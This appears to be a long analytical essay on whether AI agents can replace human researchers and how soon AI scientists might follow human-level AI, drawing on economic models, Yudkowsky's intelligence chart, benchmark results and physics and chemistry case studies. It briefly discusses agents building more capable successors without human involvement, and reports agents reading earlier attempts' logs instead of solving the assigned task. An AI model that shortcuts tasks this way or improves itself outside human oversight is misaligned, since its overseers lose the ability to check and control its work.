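Agents are much better value than people on a small budget, but people overtake them on a large one. For the same reason, a laboratory can't double its results by running a successful agent twice. In the example, agents pick 43% of the apples with the first $200,000, another 6% with the second, and less than 1% with the third.

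To find the best mixture, a laboratory should spend on agents until another dollar would pick as many apples if it went to people. The amount spent on people cancels out of that comparison, leaving a fixed limit on agent spending:

$$\frac{1}{r_A}\left[\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}+\ln\left(\frac{r_A}{r_H}-1\right)\right]$$

In the example, the limit is about $220,000. A laboratory with less than that should spend everything on agents. A richer one should spend $220,000 on them and the rest on people, whether its total budget is one million dollars or a hundred million. (If agents aren't better value than people even for the first dollar, it should spend nothing on them.)

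In the model, therefore, a new agent causes a single jump in progress. Once the agent has picked most of the apples it can reach, people find the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as before. In the growth equation that Ord discusses, by contrast, AI labour is more of the same research labour, so extra agents keep speeding up progress. The results differ because most growth models describe the state of knowledge with a single number, while Cunningham and Shetty track the remaining easy and hard discoveries separately.

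They also propose measuring an agent by the amount of human work it equals before people catch up. They put this at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another, both for agents as of March 2026. The lower figure draws on a tentative estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for a single task. Whichever figure is right, adding a second agent does not double the total, because the first has already made the easiest gains.

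Results from RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks, fit this pattern. Human experts and AI agents had the same amount of time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agents. Those agents are now old, so the time people need to catch up has probably changed. The results also don't show why the agents fell behind. They may have reached a fixed limit or just used the extra time badly.

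### Is the reach fixed?

The model sharply separates apples that agents can pick from apples that they can't, which assumes that agents have no chance of solving a hard problem. If the chance is only tiny, more agents will still help. Suppose an agent finds apples ten times more slowly with each extra metre of height. Each tenfold increase in spending would then let agents reach about one metre higher, so progress would slow but not stop. METR's later measurements on NanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model quickly, show some of each pattern, since older models soon stopped improving while newer ones kept making small gains as spending rose.

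A better model raises the line, and a better harness, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, might raise it for the same model. However, a better harness may not help much with open-ended research. R&D World, a trade publication, describes an experiment in which agents failed at such research. Before it began, two-thirds of the coauthors surveyed had said that the harness might explain a failure. The team then repeated one run with a different harness and model, and saw nearly every kind of failure again. One rerun isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the original harness was not the only problem.

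Human discoveries can also create more improvements for agents to find. When someone invents a new kind of algorithm, for example, agents can tune it. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that their basic model leaves this out. With it included, agents would remain useful for longer, but they would still depend on people for the new ideas.

The basic model also assumes that people can reach every apple that agents can, which is already doubtful. Cunningham and Shetty themselves cite an AI system that beat the best human versions of one piece of graphics-chip software by more than 15%. The mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues list also suggest that AI sometimes reaches apples that people had missed. The model calls an apple "low" if an agent can pick it, so we can't use it to predict which problems will turn out to be low.

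Agents might also raise their own reach. In a second version of the model, Cunningham and Shetty let each generation of agents find improvements that make the next generation more capable. Suppose a small increase in reach gives access to new improvements, which raise the next generation's reach by 80% as much. The gains then shrink each time, and their total approaches five times the first one. If the figure is 120%, each gain is bigger than the last, and progress continues without human help. The outcome depends on how many discoveries lie just above the agents' current reach, which nobody has measured. This uncertainty is the weakest point in using the model to argue against substitution, because agents that can't do a strong researcher's work might still build agents that can.

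### Problems that may need a few able minds

Many people who work most closely with these systems think agents lack an ability that adding more agents won't supply. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, has followed AI attempts on hundreds of open questions posed by Paul Erdős. He described AI as going systematically through a long list and "knocking off the easiest of the problems". At that point AI had helped to solve about fifty, and some six hundred remained. He compares the systems to machines that can jump higher than any human and have reached the tops of the lowest walls in a mountain range. A human mathematician climbs gradually, leaving markers and working out which intermediate result to aim for. In his view, AI tools either solve a problem or fail, and they are very bad at making partial progress.

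The best reply rests on another of Tao's observations, that mathematicians have no good way to evaluate partial progress. If what's missing is a way to judge intermediate results, a better verifier might let weak systems reach hard results step by step too. A proof checker provides part of this by confirming that each small result is true. But it can't determine whether a true result is a useful step towards the main one, and that judgement is much of what makes a strong mathematician.

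Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view after letting an agent improve the training of a small language model for two days. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy said the gains were real and that he had missed them himself, but that the work was "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)". He found agents hesitant with open-ended ideas. Other tests support his view. In one, an agent made a program 142 times faster, but did so by replacing slow code with a standard library.

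Supporters of substitution can answer that much progress comes from unoriginal work. In the NanoGPT contest, one of the most admired human contributions was Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's parameters, which cut training time by 21%. Two other records cut it by 32% and 30%, mainly by borrowing existing techniques. A patient but unoriginal worker might have found those improvements. But somebody first had to invent the techniques, and a field that only borrowed would eventually run out of techniques to borrow. Muon is also valuable well beyond the contest, as it has spread to much larger models.

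Agents may also depend on well-explored subjects. In a tournament of research papers judged by an AI model, AI-written papers did better when they stayed close to a large existing literature, while human-written papers showed no such pattern. This fits the idea that AI is good at extending familiar ideas and poor at starting new ones. The judge may have preferred familiar topics, but that would probably have helped the human papers too.

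*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* more directly challenges the idea that only a few exceptional people can solve hard problems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that their field, AI safety, has far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them. They built agents to work on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and used the results to try again, and they outperformed human researchers. If a shortage of working hours holds a field back, large numbers of agents could make up the shortage. A sceptic can reply that people had already chosen this problem, and that an experiment can measure how well the strong model performs. The agents could therefore learn from each attempt, which they couldn't do if nobody yet knew what would count as progress.

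## The case for a short delay between human-level AI and AI scientists

Forecasters who expect a short delay make two separate arguments. One is that an ordinary person and a great scientist are so alike that AI will get from one level to the other quickly. The other is that most research doesn't need a great scientist, so AI won't have to reach that level.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, used to draw a chart of intelligence in his lectures, which he explains in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences, 2008). The chart is a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left. The two humans are close together, and the line continues far to the right to leave room for much greater minds. He says that in everyday life, people instead picture a line with the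 village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other.

His reason is that the two humans have practically the same brain. Each has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and the genetic differences between them are minor. Humans and chimpanzees differ far more in design. He also thought Einstein was a poor guide to what is possible, because evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and arguing over food, not for physics.

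In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) considers the argument that if tiny changes in design separate the dullest person from the sharpest, AI should cross the whole human range "in a blink", without spending years at a level where it is worth employing but not promoting. Grace calls this argument only "superficially plausible".

When the blog Overcoming Bias discussed the essay in 2008, readers found problems with it. One pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Mice are far less capable than humans, so having the same parts can't show that two minds are close in ability. Another reader, Anna Salamon, distinguished two scales that the chart could represent. If it shows how much work it takes to design a mind, the gap between chimpanzee and human is clearly much bigger than the gap between two humans, because it took evolution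 far longer to produce. If it shows what a mind can achieve, such as solving hard problems or inventing technology, it is less clear that the gap between chimpanzee and human is much bigger.

Yudkowsky accepted the distinction, but replied that achievements depend partly on circumstances. With the same mind, Einstein would have achieved much less in a lunatic asylum. Yudkowsky also imagined a virus that killed so many clever people that the whole range of IQ scores moved down by 15 points, or one standard deviation. He expected the next generation to have physicists anyway, including some people who would otherwise have managed a McDonald's, because teachers would notice them early and universities would train them.

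If he is right, scientists differ from other people partly in their training, which AI developers can supply. But the example shows only that people would still work as physicists, not that they would discover as much as their predecessors. It also covers a drop of just 15 points, and the gap between an average person and a leading physicist is probably much wider.

### Why AI crossed the human range slowly in games

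The blogger Scott Alexander originally found the chart convincing, and thought the game of Go supported it. In September 2015, no program had ever beaten a professional Go player in a fair game. Six months later, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. But Alexander reconsidered in a 2017 Slate Star Codex post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, and looked for an explanation of why programs had taken so long to cross the range of human ability in some games. Grace had found that chess programs took about 50 years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives roughly 25 years for most of the range in Go, and 40 years to get from good amateur to world-class play in checkers.

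Grace suggested that harmful mutations, which appear in every generation, make some people's brains work less well than others. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Small genetic faults could therefore explain why most people aren't Einstein without showing that an average mind would be easy to turn into his. This seems a good answer to the argument from shared brain design. Alexander thought it left too much unexplained, since the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

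Another possibility is that chess is a misleading test because brains didn't evolve to play it. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of the game's blocks, but it will be extremely slow. If human brains play chess in a similarly roundabout way, the worst players may be almost as bad as possible, so programs that start at their level have nearly the whole range of chess skill to cross. But driving uses abilities that people did evolve, such as recognising objects and moving around them, and in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed to Alexander to be stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

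A system might also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and so look human on average. Alexander agreed that this happens, but found it surprising that the average so often falls within the human range. One of his readers suggested, plausibly, that this is because people compare humans with computers only where both have a chance of winning.

A different reader blamed the method early chess programs used, which was to examine every possible sequence of moves. With thirty possible moves at each turn, looking one move further ahead takes thirty times as much computing power, so the programs improved slowly even while computers became exponentially faster. AlphaGo wasted much less time on bad moves. If this explanation is right, the time AI takes to cross the human range depends heavily on the method, and AI could cross it much faster with a better one.

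Finally, Alexander considered that the human range might be wide. He made up a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that started from zero and gained four points a year would reach the chimpanzee's level in five years, but would take 25 years to get from the average person to Einstein. As weak evidence for a wide range, he noted that the difference in size between the smallest and largest human brains is almost as large as the difference between the smallest human brains and a chimpanzee's.

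But even a wide range wouldn't guarantee a long delay. Evolution took a fairly short time to get from ape-like ancestors to humans. If intelligence increased enormously in that time, it must be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to make bigger. He acknowledged that AI progress hadn't looked like this by then.

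### The size of the gap and the time to cross it

People who argue about the chart often confuse a claim about size with a claim about time. The size of the gap is how far apart an ordinary mind and a great one are on some scale. The time needed to cross it also depends on how fast AI is improving:

$$\text{time to cross}=\frac{\text{size of the gap}}{\text{average speed of progress}}$$

On Alexander's scale, covering the 100 points between an average person and Einstein takes 25 years at four points a year, but two years at fifty points a year. Even a narrow gap can take a long time to cross if progress is slow. The chart has no units or dates, so nobody can work out a delay from it.

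In 2025, Yudkowsky responded to someone who had called the chart completely wrong. He agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism", but put the crossing at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He also said AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

This puzzled some readers, who had thought the chart's point was that intelligence could extend far beyond Einstein's. Recent AI progress has little bearing on that claim. Yudkowsky then confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein.

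Five years is short compared with AI's history, but much longer than many people who used the chart expected. In 2008, Yudkowsky himself predicted that AI would at some point make an enormous jump in capability within "weeks or hours". That prediction was about a later stage, when AI would become far smarter than anything else, so a slow crossing of the human range doesn't refute it.

*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* (Expertium, 2025) argues that AI's abilities are too jagged to fit on a single line. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write code and dozens of human languages, but when Expertium asked it for a text of exactly 269 words, it wrote 401. One commenter replied that a newer model had passed the same test, and expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single line would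 describe the change well enough.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, also rejects the idea that intelligence falls along a single line. It argues that strange errors don't prove a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excellent work on one kind of task doesn't prove broad ability.

### Imitation and knowledge

Some people still think the gap is small, and that AI is crossing it slowly because of how developers build current models. Developers first train language models to predict human-written text, which takes them from random output to roughly human ability within months. The internet has a huge amount of ordinary writing but far less that shows how great scientists think, so researchers have to find other ways to improve models beyond the ordinary level, one step at a time. If this is right, progress slows within the human range because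 imitation stops helping there, not because Einstein is far more capable than everyone else. AI that learned in some other way might not slow down at that point.

Another explanation is that models make up for weak reasoning with vast knowledge, including knowledge of how people have solved similar problems. In 2024, Karpathy observed that models are much better than people at memorising, and that examples of thinking are "entangled" with facts in their training text. Models also need far more examples than people to learn something new. If extra knowledge raises performance more slowly than extra intelligence does, systems that improve mainly by knowing more will take a long time to cross even a narrow range of ability.

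However, it may be wrong to separate intelligence from knowledge in this way, because intelligence might consist largely of knowing how to solve problems. It is also hard to tell from game-playing systems whether AI needs so many examples. Developers have made little effort to train these systems on fewer games, because practice games cost almost nothing.

A different objection to the explanation from imitation is that measured progress hasn't slowed. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take humans. Clark's *Import AI 455* (2026) gives the figures as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. The length grew eight- to tenfold each year, including the years after models had supposedly gained most of what they could from imitation.

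Defenders of the explanation reply that they mean a different slowdown. A single training run takes a model from nothing to roughly human ability in months, but further gains have required years of new research. Both sides could be right, because they measure progress over different periods. But if the defenders are right, they can still claim that the gap between human-level AI and AI scientists is small, but not that AI will cross it quickly, at least for the current kind of AI. Someone who expects a short delay would then have to rely on the steady growth continuing or on a new kind of AI.

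### Research without genius

The second argument could succeed even if Einstein is very far above the average person. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. Researchers make part of a working system bigger, fix what breaks, and then make it bigger again. They also run many variations on existing experiments. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare.

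Clark supports this with tests of the skills that such work needs:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| Compete in past machine learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |

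On the last task, a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the training four times faster. The figures come from Anthropic, which was testing its own models. AI did less well on PostTrainBench, where agents train small models further to improve their scores on a particular test. The best agents reached 25% to 28%, while the developers' own versions of those models scored 51%. That comparison may overstate the agents' ability, since they could concentrate on one test at a time.

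Clark concludes that AI can now automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but nobody yet knows how much of AI research it can automate. He sees a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He thinks uncreative systems could keep improving AI, though more slowly than creative ones.

Clark's argument depends on how much of the progress comes from rare big ideas. He quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. If people spent 1% of their research time on ideas and AI did everything else instantly, research could go up to a hundred times faster, but only five times faster if ideas took 20% of the time. Time may also be a poor measure of an idea's importance, since an idea that took a week could be worth years of routine work. His evidence therefore supports a short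 delay before AI can do ordinary AI research, but it is much weaker evidence of when AI could invent something like the transformer.

Clark himself doubts that AI can yet come up with radical new ideas. In one example, mathematicians used a system based on Gemini to work on about 700 Erdős problems. It produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians tentatively considered mildly interesting. Clark also mentions Move 37, a famously surprising move that AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol. In ten years, no more impressive flash of insight has replaced it as the standard example of AI creativity, which Clark takes as weak evidence against such creativity. The more recent mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues list make his doubts less convincing for mathematics. But Clark also warned that mathematics and computer science may be unusually well suited to AI.

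Even the greatest discoveries may take less genius than people suppose. In *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky criticises the habit of treating Einstein as if he had magical powers. Einstein knew a long history of arguments about the problem he was working on, which helped him solve it. An AI system that has read the whole literature of a field would have the same kind of help. But other physicists could read those arguments too, and few saw where they led.

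Clark's description probably fits AI research better than most sciences. AI researchers can often get better results by enlarging a system that already works, but physicists can't improve a theory that way. Computers can also quickly score the tests he cites, and many other fields don't have tests like that.

Other sciences depend on slow physical work, and Clark gives drug trials as an example. AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to find out whether it helped patients. AI could still have a scientist's ability, but the wait would delay its results and give it fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. Automated AI research might eventually produce a system that needed fewer trials, but it would still have to wait for those.

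## The case for a long delay

Most people who expect a long delay think AI with an ordinary adult's general ability would still lack something a scientist needs, and that bigger models of the same kind would lack it too. They don't base their case on slow experiments such as drug trials.

### The excellent student

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, bases his argument in *The Einstein AI model* (2025) on his own career. He had always been a top student and could predict exam questions. When he started a PhD, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher. He couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book, except rather useless variations on known theories, and he found it hard to question what he had learned.

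Wolf thinks developers are training AI to be the same kind of student. Models learn from what people have already written, and developers test them on hard questions that have known answers. A breakthrough often begins when somebody rejects the textbooks, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. Wolf thinks such shifts happen only once or twice a year but account for most scientific progress. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that a great discovery is usually the most interesting answer rather than the most likely one.

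According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Tom Zahavy thinks the step AI models are missing is coming up with new assumptions. He accepts that they can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He thinks a model could probably even derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but that it couldn't have come up with them itself, because nothing in the existing language provided a template for them.

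The best reply to Wolf is that, by his own account, being an excellent student was enough to make him an average researcher. If AI followed the same path, it could work as an average researcher soon after it became an excellent student. His argument therefore supports a long delay before AI makes revolutionary discoveries, but not before it does ordinary research.

Wolf also expected models to be "yes-men", and some recent results make that look doubtful. According to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. In some cases its answer differed from that of the experts, who then found small mistakes in their own work. But correcting a calculation is much easier than noticing that a whole field has made a false assumption.

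AI's recent successes in mathematics are consistent with Wolf's view, because he predicted that models would soon write proofs more elegant than the best human ones. He wouldn't count such a proof as a revolution, just as he doesn't count Move 37. That move answered a question that the rules of Go had already set, whereas he thinks the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing Go itself.

Physicists have had a similar experience with AI so far. In early 2026, Andrew Strominger of Harvard gave OpenAI's models a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how one model proposed an answer and another proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger wasn't sure he could ever have solved it himself. But he had carefully chosen a problem that physicists understood well enough to state clearly.

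*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. It gives examples of AI finding solutions and equations, but puts a question mark where an AI-made framework would go. It also points out that human incentives have recently led AI research to favour prediction over explanation. Perhaps AI hasn't invented frameworks partly because few people have tried to make it.

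### Discoveries the model hasn't seen

Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that it couldn't have read about, to see whether it would start asking the right questions. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) describes a similar trial by José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, two microbiologists at Imperial College London. They had worked out how a type of virus spreads its genetic information but hadn't published the answer. They put the question to Google's "AI co-scientist", a group of agents that propose and rank hypotheses. It gave them a number of poor ideas, along with the hypothesis they had already confirmed.

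This counts against Wolf's claim that models hadn't produced new knowledge by connecting separate facts. It also partly reverses his picture, since Costa thought he and Penadés had been slow because they kept thinking along the same lines. But the two scientists supplied the question, which Penadés called the most valuable part, and the clues were already in the literature.

A stricter version would use a model trained only on text from before a discovery. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing whether an AI system can rediscover known breakthroughs on its own. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a similar test in early 2026. Elon Musk objected that Einstein was a complete exception, so the test would measure superintelligence rather than human-level ability. If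 Musk is right, a model could fail the test and still be a good ordinary scientist. But his objection assumes, as Wolf believes, that there is a wide gap between general human ability and Einstein's.

Researchers have started to build the models that such a test needs. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, which its developers say is the largest so far. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text published before 1931. Old books have to be scanned, which introduces errors. A model trained on text from standard scanning software performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Some later knowledge also got into the training data, including information about the Second World War, because libraries misdate books and old texts are reprinted with new prefaces.

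Such leaks are hard to rule out. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers measure how badly a model predicts a description of each event, then ask it questions about the event. Prediction generally gets worse after the cutoff date, but they don't consider this proof that nothing leaked. Telling a modern model to act as if it lived in the past doesn't solve the problem either. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports unconvincing results from this approach, and some models wrote that they were unfamiliar with something "as of 1914".

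A historical test would therefore be hard to interpret for now. A leaked page might have helped a model that rediscovered relativity, while a model that didn't might have failed because it was small and had learned from bad scans.

Another approach is to disguise the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence rather than patching up the old view. The test covered three historical episodes and two invented ones. With the original names, a 20-billion-parameter model chose correctly 87% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. It still recognised relativity every time from the formula.

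This suggests that the model was remembering history instead of judging the theories. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because its score also fell from 83% to 25% on the two invented episodes, which it couldn't have read about. Meaningful names may make theories easier to understand. The test also used one fairly small model and only five episodes.

ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, puts agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules instead of relying on history. In early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of working out the rules. These worlds can test whether AI can discover unfamiliar laws, but not whether it would think to look for them, since looking for them is the assigned task. The strongest evidence against Wolf would be a model that, with no hint of where to look, identified an assumption its field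 later abandoned.

### How developers train and use agents

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument about the natural sciences. They accept that AI can work independently in mathematics, where a proof checker reports errors within seconds, so AI's mathematical results don't count against their argument. Their main example is the search for solid electrolytes, materials that would carry ions through a battery in place of a liquid.

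Bisht and colleagues start with the choice of problem. AI can look for a material that conducts ions well, but people decide whether conductivity matters more than, say, ease of manufacture. They think AI is also making people's choices worse by drawing scientists to problems that are easy to measure. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.63%.

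That shows how scientists use AI, but not whether AI could choose well. The physicist Mario Krenn asked more than 100 researchers to rate research ideas that an AI system had written for them. Most of the ideas got the lowest score, Quanta Magazine reports, but the researchers rated about a quarter "interesting" or "very interesting". This is weak evidence of taste, since someone still had to pick out the good ideas, but it shows that AI can suggest questions scientists would like to pursue.

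Published papers also leave out much of what scientists know. They rarely mention which chemicals vary between suppliers, or which materials several laboratories tried and gave up on. Larger models trained on the same papers wouldn't learn these things, but developers could collect the missing records. Bisht and colleagues themselves cite a model that learned from unpublished failed experiments and beat experienced chemists at predicting how to make new compounds.

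Bisht and colleagues also argue that training on the literature biases models against ideas that contradict it. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a crystal pattern that was impossible under the accepted theory, and they think a model would probably have dismissed it. But most human experts were hostile to the finding for years, so the example shows only that AI might be as conservative as a typical scientist.

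Further training may then make models more alike, because developers adjust them towards answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer familiar ones. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four companies to propose hypotheses extending 102 published papers, then scored how similar the hypotheses were in meaning. On the materials science papers, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.72, and answers from different companies' models were nearly as close, at 0.64. Asking ten models once each, instead of one model ten times, raised the effective number of different hypotheses only from 2.9 to 3.6.

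This weakens Singer and Garzino Demo's hope that differently built models would give a team real variety. It doesn't show that raters' preferences caused the similarity, though, because the models also learned from much of the same text. Ten human scientists who had just read the same paper might also propose similar extensions.

Bisht and colleagues' most direct evidence about scientific reasoning comes from another team's study of more than 25,000 agent runs. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and changed their minds after contrary evidence in only 26% of cases. Most tests wouldn't reveal this because they reward a single correct prediction and don't follow an investigation over weeks. This is a good reason to distrust high scores on these tests, but the tests can't establish that AI lacks an ability either.

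Finally, they point to the gap between computer predictions and real materials. Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, but other scientists had independently made only 736 of them when DeepMind published the work. The rest weren't necessarily wrong, since nobody could have tried them all. They also argue that current agents have no way to use laboratory results to correct the models that made the predictions.

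Bisht and colleagues conclude that larger models and better harnesses won't be enough. In the study of agent runs, the choice of model explained 41.4% of the variation in success that the study could account for, while the harness explained 1.5%. So they are probably right that better harnesses won't help much, but better models might. They don't claim that AI scientists are impossible, and they suggest remedies such as training in scientific simulators and keeping public records of failed hypotheses. The delay would then depend on how quickly developers adopted such remedies. It would be strong evidence against their position if an agent chose its own problem in chemistry, revised its hypothesis after a surprising measurement and produced a material that other laboratories wanted.

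### Carrying out the experiments

Wolf thinks AI is good at execution and poor at original ideas. In *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argued almost the opposite, that models could already generate highly novel ideas but couldn't run and check the experiments needed to test them.

The case for a long delay rested partly on tests of research engineering. In one, AI agents had to reproduce machine learning papers from scratch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 1.8% on the parts that checked whether the code ran properly and 0.7% on the parts that compared its results with the published ones.

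They also used an AI reviewer, DeepReviewer-14B, to assess 28 papers written by five AI systems. A rating of 6 out of 10 meant acceptable quality.

| System | Papers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Zochi | 2 | 4.63 |
| CycleResearcher-12B | 6 | 3.75 |
| AI Scientist | 10 | 3.35 |
| HKUSD AI Researcher | 7 | 2.57 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 3 | 2.33 |

The reviewer found weak experiments in all 28 papers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the developers may have picked their best papers to make public.

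But the assessment doesn't fit their argument well. The reviewer also questioned the novelty of 25 of the papers, which suggests ideas were a problem too. And AI Scientist v2 came last, although Zhu and colleagues report that its work had received review scores above the average acceptance threshold for human papers. Either its three papers varied a lot in quality, or the AI reviewer was harsher than human ones.

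These results describe systems from 2025 and earlier, and newer systems have badly weakened the argument. According to Clark's figures, the best score on the machine learning contests that Zhu and colleagues cite had nearly quadrupled by February 2026.

Checking research remains slow, even when AI does the rest quickly. Sky News Arabia describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic in high-energy physics and drafted a paper within hours, but people took weeks to check it. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released an 83-page paper on quantum gravity that he had written with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that one physicist pointed out problems caused by the AI, while another critic called the paper a "publicity stunt". If outside scientists could regularly repeat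 AI-run experiments without having to fix them first, most of Zhu and colleagues' argument would no longer hold.

### Learning a field from little data

New PhD students know little about their specialism, but after some months of reading, trying things and making mistakes, they start to develop a feel for it. Today's models mostly can't do this. Developers usually stop updating a model's parameters after training, so an agent that works on a project for months can take notes but doesn't become more skilled.

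Notes help. Bisht and colleagues mention a system that stayed coherent over 200 agent runs by keeping a shared, structured record, but they think research needs more than a record. For example, if a measurement shows that ions move through a material in an unexpected way, the agent has to find every earlier conclusion that depended on the old view and decide how far to trust each one.

The shortage of data is worst in new fields. Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist who works on biology, points out in Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used decades of experimental results that cost about $20 billion to produce. Most fields have no comparable data. Shalyt and colleagues add that the deepest discoveries in physics often begin where data are scarce or misunderstood.

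AI can partly make up for slow learning with what it already knows, and copies could share any skill that one of them learned. The length of the delay also depends on how human-level AI is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition includes learning from recent experience, so slow learning would postpone human-level AI as well, and the delay after it might still be short. Under a looser definition, which current models might meet without learning this way, the delay could be long. An agent that was clearly better at an unfamiliar subject in its sixth month than in its first, without any retraining by its developers, would be strong evidence against this argument. The 49 solved physics problems are not such evidence, because they were new problems in established fields.

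### Waiting for nature

Even an AI system as able as a great scientist would have to wait for experiments. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), written by a theoretical physicist, argues that reasoning alone cannot settle a question about nature. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that had been known for decades, but physicists also wanted to test a new prediction. That test came in 1919, when astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight during an eclipse. Physicists already have several theories of quantum gravity but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them, and a better theory from an AI system would face the same problem.

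Waiting can take up most of a project. In 2014, Krenn's program Melvin worked out overnight how to observe a quantum state, after he and his colleagues had failed for months. They then needed four more years to make the experiment work.

Suppose a project takes five years because it needs ten rounds, each with three months of thinking followed by three months in the laboratory, and each round depends on the one before. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take two and a half years. To go much faster, AI would have to choose experiments well enough to need fewer rounds, or make each experiment quicker. With five rounds instead of ten, the project would take 15 months.

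Some experiments are already getting quicker. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes work at Yale in which Claude controls laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and collects the data. Claude can do a week's worth of human work in a night. This weakens Bisht and colleagues' claim that agents can't learn from physical results, at least where computers control the whole experiment. But making a new material can take months, and automation can't make a patient's disease develop faster.

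Slow experiments delay scientific results, and they could also delay AI's ability to do science if AI learns it through practice. A model can attempt thousands of proofs in a day and find out which are right, but it might get only four results a year from a laboratory that makes new materials. Bisht and colleagues suggest that simulators would give it far more practice, though the model might also learn the simulators' mistakes. If models trained mainly in simulators turned out to choose good experiments in real laboratories, slow experiments would no longer be a strong reason to expect AI scientists to arrive late.

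## Do more attempts reach harder results?

Repeated sampling is the simplest form of substitution to test. Researchers let a weak model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times and see whether it solves the problems a stronger model solves. They have mostly done this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

### What thousands of attempts add

In 2024, *Large Language Monkeys* argued for giving a model many attempts at each problem. In its best-known test, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

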